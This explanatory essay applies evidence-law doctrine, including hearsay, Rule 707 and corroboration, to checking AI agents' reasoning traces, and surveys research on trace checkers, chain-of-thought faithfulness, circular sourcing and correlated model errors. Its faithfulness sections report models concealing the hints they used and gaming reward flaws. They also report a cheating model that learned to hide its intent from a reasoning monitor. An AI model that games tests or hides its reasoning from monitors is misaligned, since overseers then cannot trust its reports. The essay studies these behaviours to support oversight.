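Under Rule 703, an expert's opinion can be admissible even when the information behind it isn't, if experts in the field would reasonably rely on that kind of information. The drafters had in mind a doctor who makes life-and-death decisions using what relatives, nurses and technicians report. The doctor may give a diagnosis in court, but the relatives' statements don't become evidence. The party offering the opinion may tell the jury about those statements only if their value in helping the jury assess the opinion substantially outweighs the risk of prejudice.

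The Supreme Court called this arrangement into question in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024). One forensic analyst had tested suspected drugs, and another testified at trial using the first analyst's notes. Arizona argued that the notes only explained the second analyst's opinion. The Court answered that the notes could support the opinion only if they were true, so the prosecution was using them for their truth, and the defendant had a right to confront their author. The Committee found lower courts split on whether an expert may still rely on such a report without disclosing it, though most seem to think not. The Committee expects the Supreme Court to settle the question and has postponed any change to Rule 703.

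*Smith* rests on a criminal defendant's constitutional rights, but its reasoning about what supports an opinion applies to any inference. If an agent concludes from the clerk's entry that the pump is "probably certified", that conclusion supports nothing unless the entry is reliable, even if the agent calls it an expert judgement. Rule 703's limit on disclosure seems wrong for agents. The limit exists because jurors might misuse what they hear, but a building manager can't discount an answer for resting on a second-hand remark without being told that it does.

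### Steps that anyone can check

An argument is deductively valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. A reader can check this without knowing anything about the author, so a correct proof is just as good when it comes from a habitual liar. A judgement such as "This contractor's records look trustworthy" may be right, but it contains no steps to check, so anyone who accepts it is relying on whoever made it.

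Even a valid argument like line (e) needs support for its premises. The philosopher Ernest Adams studied how uncertainty passes through a valid argument and showed that the conclusion's probability of being false is at most the sum of the premises' probabilities of being false. If the premises have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

P(conclusion) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)].

If a conclusion follows from three premises that are each 90% probable, it is at least 70% probable, whether or not the premises are independent. With fifty premises at 99% each, that minimum falls to 50%. The conclusion may be more probable than that for other reasons, but an agent can reason perfectly through a long trace and still have little assurance that its conclusion is true.

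A computer-checked proof can be accepted without considering whether a professor, a student or a language model wrote it. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, someone writes out a proof in enough detail for a small program called the kernel to check every step. A reader still has to trust the kernel and check that the formal statement means what everyone thinks it means.

The second condition can cause trouble. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof of problem 124 on a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems. The website's wording let the number 1 count among certain powers, which made the problem much easier than another version in the literature. The proof was correct, but it didn't settle the harder version. Similarly, somebody could easily get Lean to confirm that 24 months after May 2025 is May 2027,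 but the proof wouldn't show that a particular pump has a certificate.

### Checking steps automatically

Most steps in a trace are in ordinary language, which no kernel can check, so researchers use language models to check them. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,400 worked solutions to mathematics problems and had human experts mark the earliest wrong step in each, if there was one. A checker had to identify that step or report that there was none. The score combined its accuracy on faulty and sound solutions, so a checker that flagged everything would score zero. GPT-4o scored 61.9 out of 100 and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9. Both date from 2024, and newer models are far better at mathematics. Probably more important, many solutions to the harder problems had the right final answer but contained a wrong step, so a correct answer doesn't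 show that the working is correct.

Checkers can also report faults that aren't there. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained a model to grade proofs and explain what was wrong with them. The grader could earn full reward by giving a bad proof a low score, even if the problems it cited didn't exist. So they trained a second model to judge whether the cited problems were real, and used its judgement in the grader's reward. The average quality of the grader's explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the second model measured this. A proof-writing model trained against this grader scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very difficult university mathematics competition.

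Agents' traces have proved much harder to check. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems and asked models to find the agent and the step responsible. The method that was best at naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, but it found the right step only 14.2% of the time. In *TRAIL* (2025), Deshpande and colleagues had people annotate errors in 148 long agent traces. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on finding and classifying those errors.

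These are early results, and the comparison with mathematics isn't quite fair. A step in a proof is right or wrong according to rules that the checker knows. Zhang and colleagues defined the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success, so the human annotators had to imagine how the run would have gone with that step corrected. An agent's step can also depend on a web page that the checker never sees. Kumar and colleagues found that even a much better checker couldn't make up for a missing source.

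Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 5% of steps are wrong and that a decent checker flags 80% of the wrong steps and 5% of the right ones. A flagged step is then wrong only about 46% of the time (0.04 out of 0.0875), so the agent should recheck it rather than simply delete it. A step that passes is wrong about 1.1% of the time. If all 40 steps in a trace pass, the chance that at least one is wrong is still about 36%, assuming the errors are independent.

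### When the author is a machine

The checker's verdict is itself a judgement made by a machine. American courts usually hold that the hearsay rule doesn't apply to machines as sources.

The best-known case is *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). Border agents arrested Lizarraga-Tirado at night in a remote area near the Mexican border, and the government charged him with illegally re-entering the United States. He said he had been on the Mexican side. One of the agents had recorded the position with a GPS device. The prosecution produced a Google Earth image in which a digital tack labelled with those coordinates appeared just north of the border.

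The federal appeals court treated the satellite image like a photograph, which contains no assertion. The tack and its label were harder, because they clearly asserted that a certain point was in a certain place. The court thought a tack placed by hand would have been hearsay. But Google Earth places a tack automatically when someone types in coordinates, so the assertion came from the program, and the hearsay rule covers only statements by a person. The court said possible malfunctions were a matter for the rules on authentication, which the defence had not invoked.

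The exemption covers only what the machine contributes. A person's email is still that person's statement after a server stores it, and the words "contractor says pump passed" are still the clerk's after a tool returns them. If a human assistant had told the court that two sources confirmed the test, as in line (d), a lawyer could have objected to hearsay. When a sub-agent generates the same sentence, the sentence itself arguably isn't hearsay, though it is just as likely to mislead.

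Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that courts were right to distinguish machines from people but wrong to conclude that machines needed so little scrutiny. Machines have their own dangers. One is falsehood by design, as when Volkswagen programmed its cars to recognize emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Another is inarticulateness, where the output is so terse or badly labelled that people misread it. A third is analytical error, which can come from a bug, a poor input or a mistaken assumption. For example, breath-alcohol machines commonly assume that alcohol is 2,100 times as concentrated in blood as in breath, but the real ratio varies from person to person.

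An oath addresses none of these, and excluding all machine output from court would lose much good evidence. Roth therefore put more weight on testing the machine, giving the other side access to it, and comparing its outputs across cases. An agent can copy much of this. For example, someone can find out how far to trust a sub-agent that reports "two sources confirm" by giving it fifty sets of documents with a known number of independent sources and counting its mistakes.

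Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, prefers to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and use the hearsay rule's exceptions to determine which ones to admit. According to his abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. The hearsay rule would exclude the same conclusion if it came from the officer's friend. The Advisory Committee doubts that the hearsay rule suits AI, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

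That objection isn't decisive, since courts exclude plenty of hearsay because no one can question the speaker. A bigder difficulty is that many hearsay exceptions rest on human motives. A patient tells the doctor the truth to get well, and a language model has no comparable reason to be accurate. Bellin's approach is still useful for traces because it makes the agent look for a reason to trust each machine in the chain instead of accepting machine output automatically. Roth's tests are a good way to supply that reason.

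### Proposed Rule 707

The federal judiciary has tried to write a reliability test of this sort. The version of Rule 707 released for comment in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert. *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) explains that the machine's output would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if that rule would have applied to the same conclusion from a human witness. Suppose a police officer runs a facial-recognition program and reads out the match without knowing how the program works. A human expert who compared the faces would have to satisfy Rule 702, but it isn't clear that the officer would. The proposal would have made the program's match meet the same requirements as the expert's conclusion.

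The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) received more than 70 written comments, most of which called "machine-generated" too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) observed that the term literally includes a computer printout. Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The objection in *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* is that judges would have to become experts on training data.

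Another complaint was that Rule 702 was written for people. A submission in the hearing packet of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) argued that the committee should set standards for machines directly, so that readers would not have to work out how terms meant for human experts apply to machines. The drawback is that the same AI output would then have to meet different requirements depending on whether an expert presented it.

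People also disagreed about timing. Some saw no problem yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that AI output was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. The national association of criminal defence lawyers, NACDL (2026), asked the committee to pause, though defence lawyers might have been expected to welcome the rule. Some critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without human experts, but Roth answered that the existing rules already let them.

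In May 2026 the committee redrafted the proposal. The new text covers "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, but a court could accept other proof, such as validation tests, in exceptional circumstances. Under the accompanying note, judges should consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether someone can reproduce its output, and whether outsiders have evaluated it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find it unreliable, unless an expert can show how it was trained and that it rarely makes mistakes.

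The committee decided not to publish this version until it heard from technology experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. In August, the Judicial Conference's *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026) covered changes to Evidence Rules 104 and 902, but not Rule 707.

The experts attended a meeting in Boston on 15 October. LCJ represents corporations and defence lawyers, and its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* said beforehand that the meeting's purpose was to decide whether Rule 707 and the draft rule on deepfakes were needed at all. The meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes, according to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026). By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges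 Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project, amid worries about the burden on lawyers and how to define AI. Federal courts therefore still have no special reliability rule for AI output presented without an expert.

### Does the text report the reasoning?

The concern in the redrafted note is systems that nobody can explain. Language models pose an additional problem because they readily produce explanations of their own answers, and these may be wrong. Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it accurately reflects what led the model to its answer.

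Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning shows what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers, or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, it had almost certainly used the hint (the researchers corrected for random changes). In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both rates were lower on harder questions.

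The researchers also trained a model in six settings where it could earn reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Given these results, an agent's reasoning can still be good evidence of the influences it mentions, but nearly useless for ruling out others. Suppose a model mentions a hint 25% of the time when it used one, as above, and, for illustration, wrongly says it used one 1% of the time when it didn't. An admission then has a likelihood ratio of 25:1, which is strong evidence that the hint mattered. Silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.99, or about 0.76, so if the chance that the model used the hint was 50%, silence lowers it only to about 43%. Similarly, if the manager's request added "we need this signed off today" and the agent's reasoning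 didn't mention it, that would be very weak evidence that the remark had no influence.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal features that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. That isn't how it got the answer, but a step checker would pass the explanation because the method is correct.

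Models also produce misleading reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) tested models on pairs of questions like "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time, which suggests that it was biased towards yes and produced arguments to fit. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13% of pairs, compared with 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. The test detects only this kind of inconsistency, so a low rate doesn't show that the reasoning is otherwise faithful.

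Whether the trace shows the real reasoning seems to depend a lot on how much the model needs the text. A model can follow a hint to answer C without writing anything down. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) made the hidden task difficult enough that a model had to work through it in writing. The models then usually revealed what they were doing, and needed substantial help to hide it.

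### Records written for a reader

*Palmer v. Hoffman*, the case about the railroad accident report, depended on a similar difference. The train's engineer gave his statement to a railroad official and a representative of the state's utilities commission two days after the collision, and died before the trial. The railroad's trustees argued that the statement was a business record because the railroad regularly took such statements. Justice Douglas replied that the "primary utility" of such reports was "in litigating, not in railroading". A railroad needs accurate timetables and payrolls to operate, but it doesn't need accurate accounts of crossing accidents.

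The same reasoning trace can contain text the agent relies on, like the payroll, and text that only justifies an answer, like the accident report. If an agent writes down a subtotal and then adds to it, an error in the subtotal will usually make the answer wrong, so the agent has a reason to get it right. If it writes a paragraph justifying an answer it could have given anyway, an error in the paragraph doesn't affect the answer.

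A record written for a reader can still be reliable, as payrolls generally are, but the reader becomes a problem when the writer does better by pleasing them than by being accurate. Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, studied a model that cheated on programming tasks by making tests pass without solving the problem. A second model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the first model's reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions. The researchers then trained the first model with a penalty whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed the intention in its reasoning.

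By then, the text resembled the accident report. So it matters whether a developer has trained a model on how its reasoning looks, though the trace won't show this. An ordinary final explanation is even more doubtful, because developers almost always train models to write explanations that people like.

### When a self-report counts as evidence

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (September 2026) proposes a stricter test for a model's statements about itself. Šekrst borrows the word "admissibility" from the courts and asks when a model's statement about its own inner states is evidence of those states. The example is consciousness, but the test doesn't depend on it.

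Šekrst used two families of small models whose developers had released their training data and intermediate versions. The finished OLMo 2 model denied being conscious 23 times out of 25 when asked whether it was. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious 19 times out of 25. Even asking it for a one-word answer without hedging reduced the denials to 15.

The denials can be traced to the example conversations that developers later used to turn the model into an assistant. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurred about 2,664 times per billion tokens (pieces of words) in those conversations, compared with 0.28 times per billion in one collection of pretraining text and never in the 383 billion tokens of another. When Šekrst removed the formatting that marks an assistant's turn, most of the trained behaviour disappeared, and the share of answers to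 plain questions that claimed an inner life rose from 8.0% to 32.4%.

Šekrst concludes that neither the denials nor the claims are admissible, and proposes three conditions for a self-report:

- **Frame invariance:** the answer stays the same when someone rewords the question without changing what it asks.
- **Self-specificity:** "I" refers to the system that produces the report, under all those wordings.
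- **Provenance:** either no stage of training deliberately made this form of words the default, or the report demonstrably depends on an internal state that researchers can identify separately from the report.

The second half of the provenance condition matters most for deployed assistants, which have all had the later training. People also learn their words for feelings from others, so human reports would fail the first half. They pass the second because the capacity to make them depends on people's actual states. Reports of pain, for example, generally change with the strength of the stimulus. Šekrst requires only that the capacity producing a report depend on actual states, not that each report vary in this way.

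It also isn't enough to find something inside a model that changes its reports. In a 2026 study that Šekrst discusses, Kim and colleagues steered models using the difference between their internal activity when they claimed consciousness and when they denied it. This changed what the models said, but the difference was itself derived from their reports, so it may show only how a model prepares to produce such a sentence. Lindsey (2025) avoided this problem by inserting the representation of a known concept into a model and asking whether it noticed anything. The best Claude models correctly reported the concept about 20% of the time, and almost never reported one when Lindsey had inserted nothing.

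The models that Šekrst tested had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for much larger ones. The requirement of frame invariance may also be too strict for practical use, since a person who is evasive about money with a boss may still answer an accountant accurately. But the provenance condition fits questions about reasoning better than it fits consciousness, because researchers can often establish independently what influenced an answer, as the hint experiments did by adding or removing the hint. The models in those experiments usually did not mention the hint, so by Šekrst's standard they had only a weak capacity to report what influenced them.

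The pump agent's explanation for writing "certified" would need the same kind of support. If it answers "because the log showed a pass", that may be true, but it may also be the sort of thing assistants have learned to write when people ask for reasons.

### What a check on the text can certify

Whether the trace shows the agent's real reasoning matters little for a deductive step. A reader can confirm the calculation in line (e) even if the agent guessed the date and made up the working afterwards. A reader can likewise check a quotation against the log.

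For a judgement, the written reasons can't play the same role. Suppose that the agent writes, "The clerk's entries are consistent and detailed, so I consider the log reliable." A check can confirm that the entries are consistent and detailed. It can't establish that these features led to the verdict, or that the agent would have said anything different about a worse log. Two tests outside the text can help:

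1. Give the agent similar logs whose reliability is already known, and measure how often its verdicts are right. This is the error rate that *Daubert* asks about, and the agent's explanations don't affect it.
2. Run the agent again with a suspected influence removed, such as the manager's remark about signing off today. Repeat both versions several times, because agents vary from run to run anyway.

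If removing the remark often changes the answer from yes to no while the log stays the same, the reasons about the log explain the answer at most partly. If the answer doesn't change, that is evidence that the remark didn't influence it, but it doesn't rule out influences that nobody tested.

The first test also has a limit that courts know from human experts, which is that a good record in one subject is little evidence of reliability in another. An agent that reads maintenance logs well may not know fire regulations, so it may still have the 24 months wrong.

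## Corroboration and sources that copy one another

Line (d) of the pump trace is the sub-agent's message that two sources confirm the test. Both sources copied the maintenance log, so the agent has three documents but only one report about the pump.

Canadian case law, as quoted by the legal research company Alexi, defines corroboration as evidence from "some source other than the witness" that tends to show the witness is telling the truth. A second source is valuable because it could have contradicted the first. If the contractor lied about the test, a technician who tested the pump separately would probably have reported a failure. A page copied from the log would say "passed" whether or not the pump worked.

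### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Suppose a source reports a pass for 80% of the pumps that passed and 20% of those that didn't. One such report has a likelihood ratio of 4. Two independent sources would both report a pass with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if the pump passed and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if it didn't, so together their reports have a ratio of 16. But if the second source copied the first, it reports a pass exactly when the first does, so the probability of seeing both reports is still 0.8 or 0.2 and the ratio is still 4. If an agent starts with a 50% probability that the pump passed, two independent reports raise it to 94%, while a report and its copy raise it only to 80%. The ratio would be over a million for ten independent reports, but still 4 for one report and nine copies.

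The multiplication requires the reports to be independent only in the sense that, for a pump in a given state, one report doesn't change the probability of the other. Competent technicians will usually agree because they are testing the same pump, and their reports can still be independent in this sense. The reports would not be independent if both technicians used the same faulty gauge, even if they had never met.

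Often an agent can't tell whether one source copied another. Let c be the probability that the second source copied the first, and suppose that otherwise it reported independently. The ratio for the two reports is then

(0.64 + 0.16c) / (0.04 + 0.16c).

A 10% chance of copying lowers the ratio from 16 to 11.7, and a 50% chance lowers it to 6. Even a small chance of copying lowers the ratio substantially because independent sources rarely make the same false report (4% of the time in this example), so copying accounts for much of the false agreement.

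Two copies of the log are still good evidence that the log contained the word "passed", which would matter if somebody had altered the original. A copy also adds a little support if the person making it would have corrected an obvious mistake first, but nothing in line (d) suggests that anybody checked.

Agents can make the same mistake with each other's conclusions. In *A potential problem with group epistemics*, quevivasbien describes Bob, who reads mostly the same sources as Alice, reaches a similar view, and then becomes more confident because Alice agrees. If several people do this in turn, the earliest evidence counts most. By the time a fourth person adds up everyone's beliefs, the first person's evidence has counted four times. If that evidence was a report with a likelihood ratio of 4, the fourth person treats it as if the ratio were 4⁴ = 256.

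### When courts ask for corroboration

Common-law courts generally let a jury convict on the word of one witness. Judges once had to warn juries about relying on accomplices, children or complainants in sexual cases without corroboration, although the jury could still convict. The rule for sexual offences assumed, without good evidence, that women tend to lie about them, and many jurisdictions have since dropped it. In *Vetrovec v. The Queen* (1982), which Alexi quotes, the Supreme Court of Canada instead advised looking for confirmation where common sense calls for it, as when the prosecution depends on an accomplice. That approach suits an agent, which can't find a second source for everything but should look for one when its answer depends on a contractor with a motive to report a pass.

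Scots law generally requires corroboration in criminal cases. The High Court of Justiciary's *Reference by HMA against CLB* quotes nineteenth-century judges who held that proving a case requires two witnesses, though a single witness can prove any one fact in it. In that 2023 decision, according to the Judiciary of Scotland (2023), the court accepted that another person's evidence of a complainer's distress could corroborate her account of rape. That person had observed the distress directly, though not the crime.

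Similar accounts from two people can also corroborate each other, if the two didn't agree on a story. The Independent reported an English case in which a man's adopted daughter and stepdaughter accused him of sexual offences, and he said that they had made up the accusations together. The judge told the jurors that one girl's evidence supported the other's if they were sure that the girls had not collaborated on a false story. So the jury had to decide whether the accounts were independent before counting them as two, a check that the sub-agent behind line (d) did not make.

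### A witness's own repetitions

A witness who tells the same story ten times is still one source. In *Regina v Coll* (1889), Judge Holmes stated the classic rule that a witness's evidence "cannot be corroborated by proving statements to the same effect previously made by him". The rule applies even after the other side shows that the witness once said something different. Lawyers call the improper use of such earlier statements bolstering.

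A trial described by the North Carolina Supreme Court (1903) shows the temptation to treat repetition as further evidence. The complainant had told the same story earlier to two people, Gunter and Cobb. The prosecution called both of them and argued that her earlier statements should lead the jury to believe her. Gunter and Cobb could independently confirm that she had spoken to them, but their account of the events came only from her. A liar can also easily repeat a statement, and people tend to find a claim more believable after hearing it several times.

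An early statement does rule out some explanations, which is why American courts allow one in answer to a charge of recent fabrication. Scotland's High Court of Justiciary went further in *References by His Majesty's Advocate against PG and JM* (2024). At the prosecution's request, it rejected a 1938 rule that a complainer's prompt statement showed only that her account was consistent, and held that such a statement can corroborate her evidence even if she showed no distress. According to The Herald, the statement must be recent and made to the "first natural confidante". The Independent reported that Lady Dorrian, one of the judges, contrasted such a statement with a later account given after time for reflection.

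The Scottish court has a point in terms of likelihood ratios. People who invent an accusation months later have usually not told a friend about it on the day, so a prompt statement is evidence against late invention. But if the speaker was mistaken or lying from the start, the statement and the testimony share that error. According to Scottish Legal News' *Sexual offences*, one judge warned that the ruling effectively removes the need to corroborate the identity of the perpetrator. A prompt statement is weak protection against an honest mistake about identity, because the speaker would have made the same mistake an hour after the event.

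### LaunderBench

In circular reporting, a claim appears to have several sources, but they all got it from one another or from a single origin. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether language models notice this. In each of 100 scenarios, a model received five web pages about an invented fact, such as the founding year of the fictional town of Veramoor, so it couldn't know the answer from training. Each page showed which other pages it cited, and all the citations led back to one weak origin, such as an anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing. Some scenarios had a single chain of citations, some had every page citing the origin directly, and others had two apparently separate chains that met at the origin.

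A model that doubted everything would score perfectly on such scenarios. Jiao and colleagues therefore made 96 matched controls, in which at least two independent primary records supported the same claim.

They judged answers by a four-part policy:

- Direct or verified evidence allows the agent to state the claim as fact.
- A first-hand report allows it to attribute the claim to the person who made the report.
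- A relayed or unverified report allows only a hedged answer.
- An inference must carry a label saying that it is one.

Under this policy, the agent could say that the pump "reportedly passed", because the clerk relayed what the contractor said. It would have to present the May 2027 expiry date as its own inference. The policy is strict, since the agent would have to attribute even an honest technician's first-hand report rather than state it as fact. Jiao and colleagues treat the policy as a convention for the experiment, and their main results depend only on whether an answer presented the claim as established.

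In many scenarios, the weakness was apparent from the origin's own text. Jiao and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test with 100 pairs of page sets, all in the same neutral style. The two sets in each pair differed only in two citation links, which gave the pages one origin in the first set and two independent origins in the second. The table shows how many claims out of 100 each model presented as established.

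| Model | Weak-origin scenarios | Links-only test: one origin | Links-only test: two origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70 | 72 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 89 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 53 | 76 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 98 | 98 |
| o3 | 5 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 4 | 93 |
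| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

In the weak-origin scenarios, seven models presented 29% to 96% of the claims as fact, and the other five presented 0% to 5%. Those five also accepted 79% to 100% of the controls, so caution alone doesn't explain their low rates. Among the six models with the highest rates, 79% of the mistaken answers explicitly cited agreement between sources, the mistake in line (d). When one page had an editor's note that the figure was unverified and came from a single source, no model presented more than 4% of the claims as fact.

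Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus changed their answers decisively when the links changed. Haiku and Sonnet had done almost perfectly on the first test, apparently because they reacted to doubtful wording in the origin rather than to the shared citations. In the pump case, the maintenance log looks reliable, so an agent would have to notice that the two "confirming" sources lead back to it.

The links-only test is a little harsh, though, because its origins looked like registry entries, and a model might reasonably treat one registry entry as enough to establish a date. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that a model might read the links and still give the same answer in both cases. Opus, on the other hand, may have been too demanding, since it withheld the "established" label from half of the claims with two origins.

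### Recognizing a source and using what one knows

Jiao and colleagues also tested whether models could follow a single chain, in which a witness told a second person, who told a third, and so on for up to six steps. The model received the chain either as shuffled sentences or as an explicit list of who told whom, and had to label each person's evidence as direct observation, first-hand testimony or hearsay. Opus, Sonnet, GPT-5.5 and o3 made no mistakes in either form. GPT-4.1 called 15 of 60 relayed reports first-hand when it read sentences and only one when it had the list. GPT-4o made no mistakes with sentences, but with the list it called 29 of the 60 first-hand, and its accuracy fell to 25% at the sixth step. So giving a model a clearer record of where a claim came from doesn't guarantee that it will label the claim more accurately.

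A model that recognizes weak sourcing may still fail to take it into account when it answers. When asked directly, GPT-4o recognized weak or circular sourcing in 97 of the 100 scenarios. But when it wrote a summary and then answered from the summary alone, it presented 76 of the claims as established. Attaching its own verdict to the summary cut this to 3. In a subset of 30 scenarios, GPT-4o-mini presented 22 claims as fact after receiving the full map of citations, but none after receiving a verdict on the sources.

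Jiao and colleagues therefore propose having one capable model judge the sources and pass on its verdict. In their main test, Claude Opus read the pages and wrote a briefing and a short structured verdict. Four OpenAI models that had all done badly on their own then answered from these without seeing the pages. They presented none of the 400 weak claims (100 per model) as established and accepted all 384 controls. A fixed English sentence worked as well as the structured verdict. When Opus instead wrote its warnings in free prose, the models still rejected all the weak claims but accepted only 344 controls, because Opus sometimes added extra doubts.

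In the experiment by Louck and colleagues, by contrast, agents kept reasoning from a false claim even after it was attributed to its publisher. The results probably differ because an agent given a publisher's name must still work out how much to trust the claim, while an agent given the verdict does not. As Jiao and colleagues note, the answering models simply follow the label.

The models also follow the label when it is wrong. In another run, a weaker model wrongly labelled 41 of the weak-origin scenarios as having independent sources. The four models gave 164 answers to those scenarios, and 159 presented the claim as established. The labelling model therefore needs testing on both weak and well-supported claims. It doesn't have to be expensive, since GPT-5-mini labelled every scenario correctly.

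The exact percentages are not reliable estimates of rates in real research. Claude Opus wrote the main scenarios, and the average for the five commercial models in the high-rate group fell from 67% to 31% when o3 wrote new ones and to 39% when Gemini did. The commercial models still split into the same high-rate and low-rate groups. All the pages were synthetic, and each one showed what it cited, whereas real pages often copy without a link. The handoff tests covered only one claim at a time. The original verdict format had no label for cases like the pump's, where other pages repeat one genuine record, so Jiao and colleagues added a count of independent sources.

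A test of 20 real cases of circular reporting included the hoax that credited Alan MacMasters with inventing the toaster. GPT-4o-mini presented 12 of the false claims as established and Claude Opus presented one, although Opus's training data sometimes included the debunking. In six of the cases, a Wikipedia article had later cited pages that repeated its own unsourced statement.

### Asking one model several times

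Two answers can share an error without either copying the other. If an agent asks a model the same question five times, all five answers come from the same training. Self-consistency, a common technique, takes the most frequent answer on the assumption that wrong answers will differ from one another.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples collected by 53 people in a university course. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 usually gave the same answer to a question in at least 80% of its samples. When it did, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Agreement was a better guide to correctness for some other models and for mathematics problems with many possible answers, but it was never a strong one. GPT-4.1 is an older model without a reasoning mode, so the 48% figure is probably too high for current systems.

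More samples can make a wrong answer look better supported. If a model gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question 40% of the time, a majority of nine samples will be right only 27% of the time, even if the samples are independent. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most of the hard science problems tested. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) found that a majority of three Gemini runs scored 77.4, compared with 78.5 for an ordinary single run, because the runs misread the videos in the same ways.

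Reasoning before answering makes a model's wrong answers less frequent but more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, keeping everything else the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one mathematics test, the probability rose from 38% to 51%. But the models also made far fewer mistakes, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled, so voting was about as useful as before relative to the room left for improvement. An agent that sees five matching wrong answers is still worse off than one that sees five different ones, because it has no disagreement to warn it of a mistake.

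### Asking several models

Using models from different companies seems a better way to get independent answers, but those models can still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using existing answers from hundreds of models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

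A standard formula converts the average correlation between errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent votes. For N voters, it is

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which count as only 2.6 independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence implied or contradicted another. The correlation among them was 0.39, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model scored 71.8% and independent voters with the same individual abilities would have scored about 94%. On two other datasets, the panel did worse than its best member. Kohli's answer key was the majority view of 100 people on questions where people often disagree, so some of the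 shared "errors" may have been defensible, and the result probably looks worse than it would on questions with clear answers.

Models also make the same errors on other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three models making trading calls had an error correlation of 0.96, so together they were worth only 1.03 independent votes.

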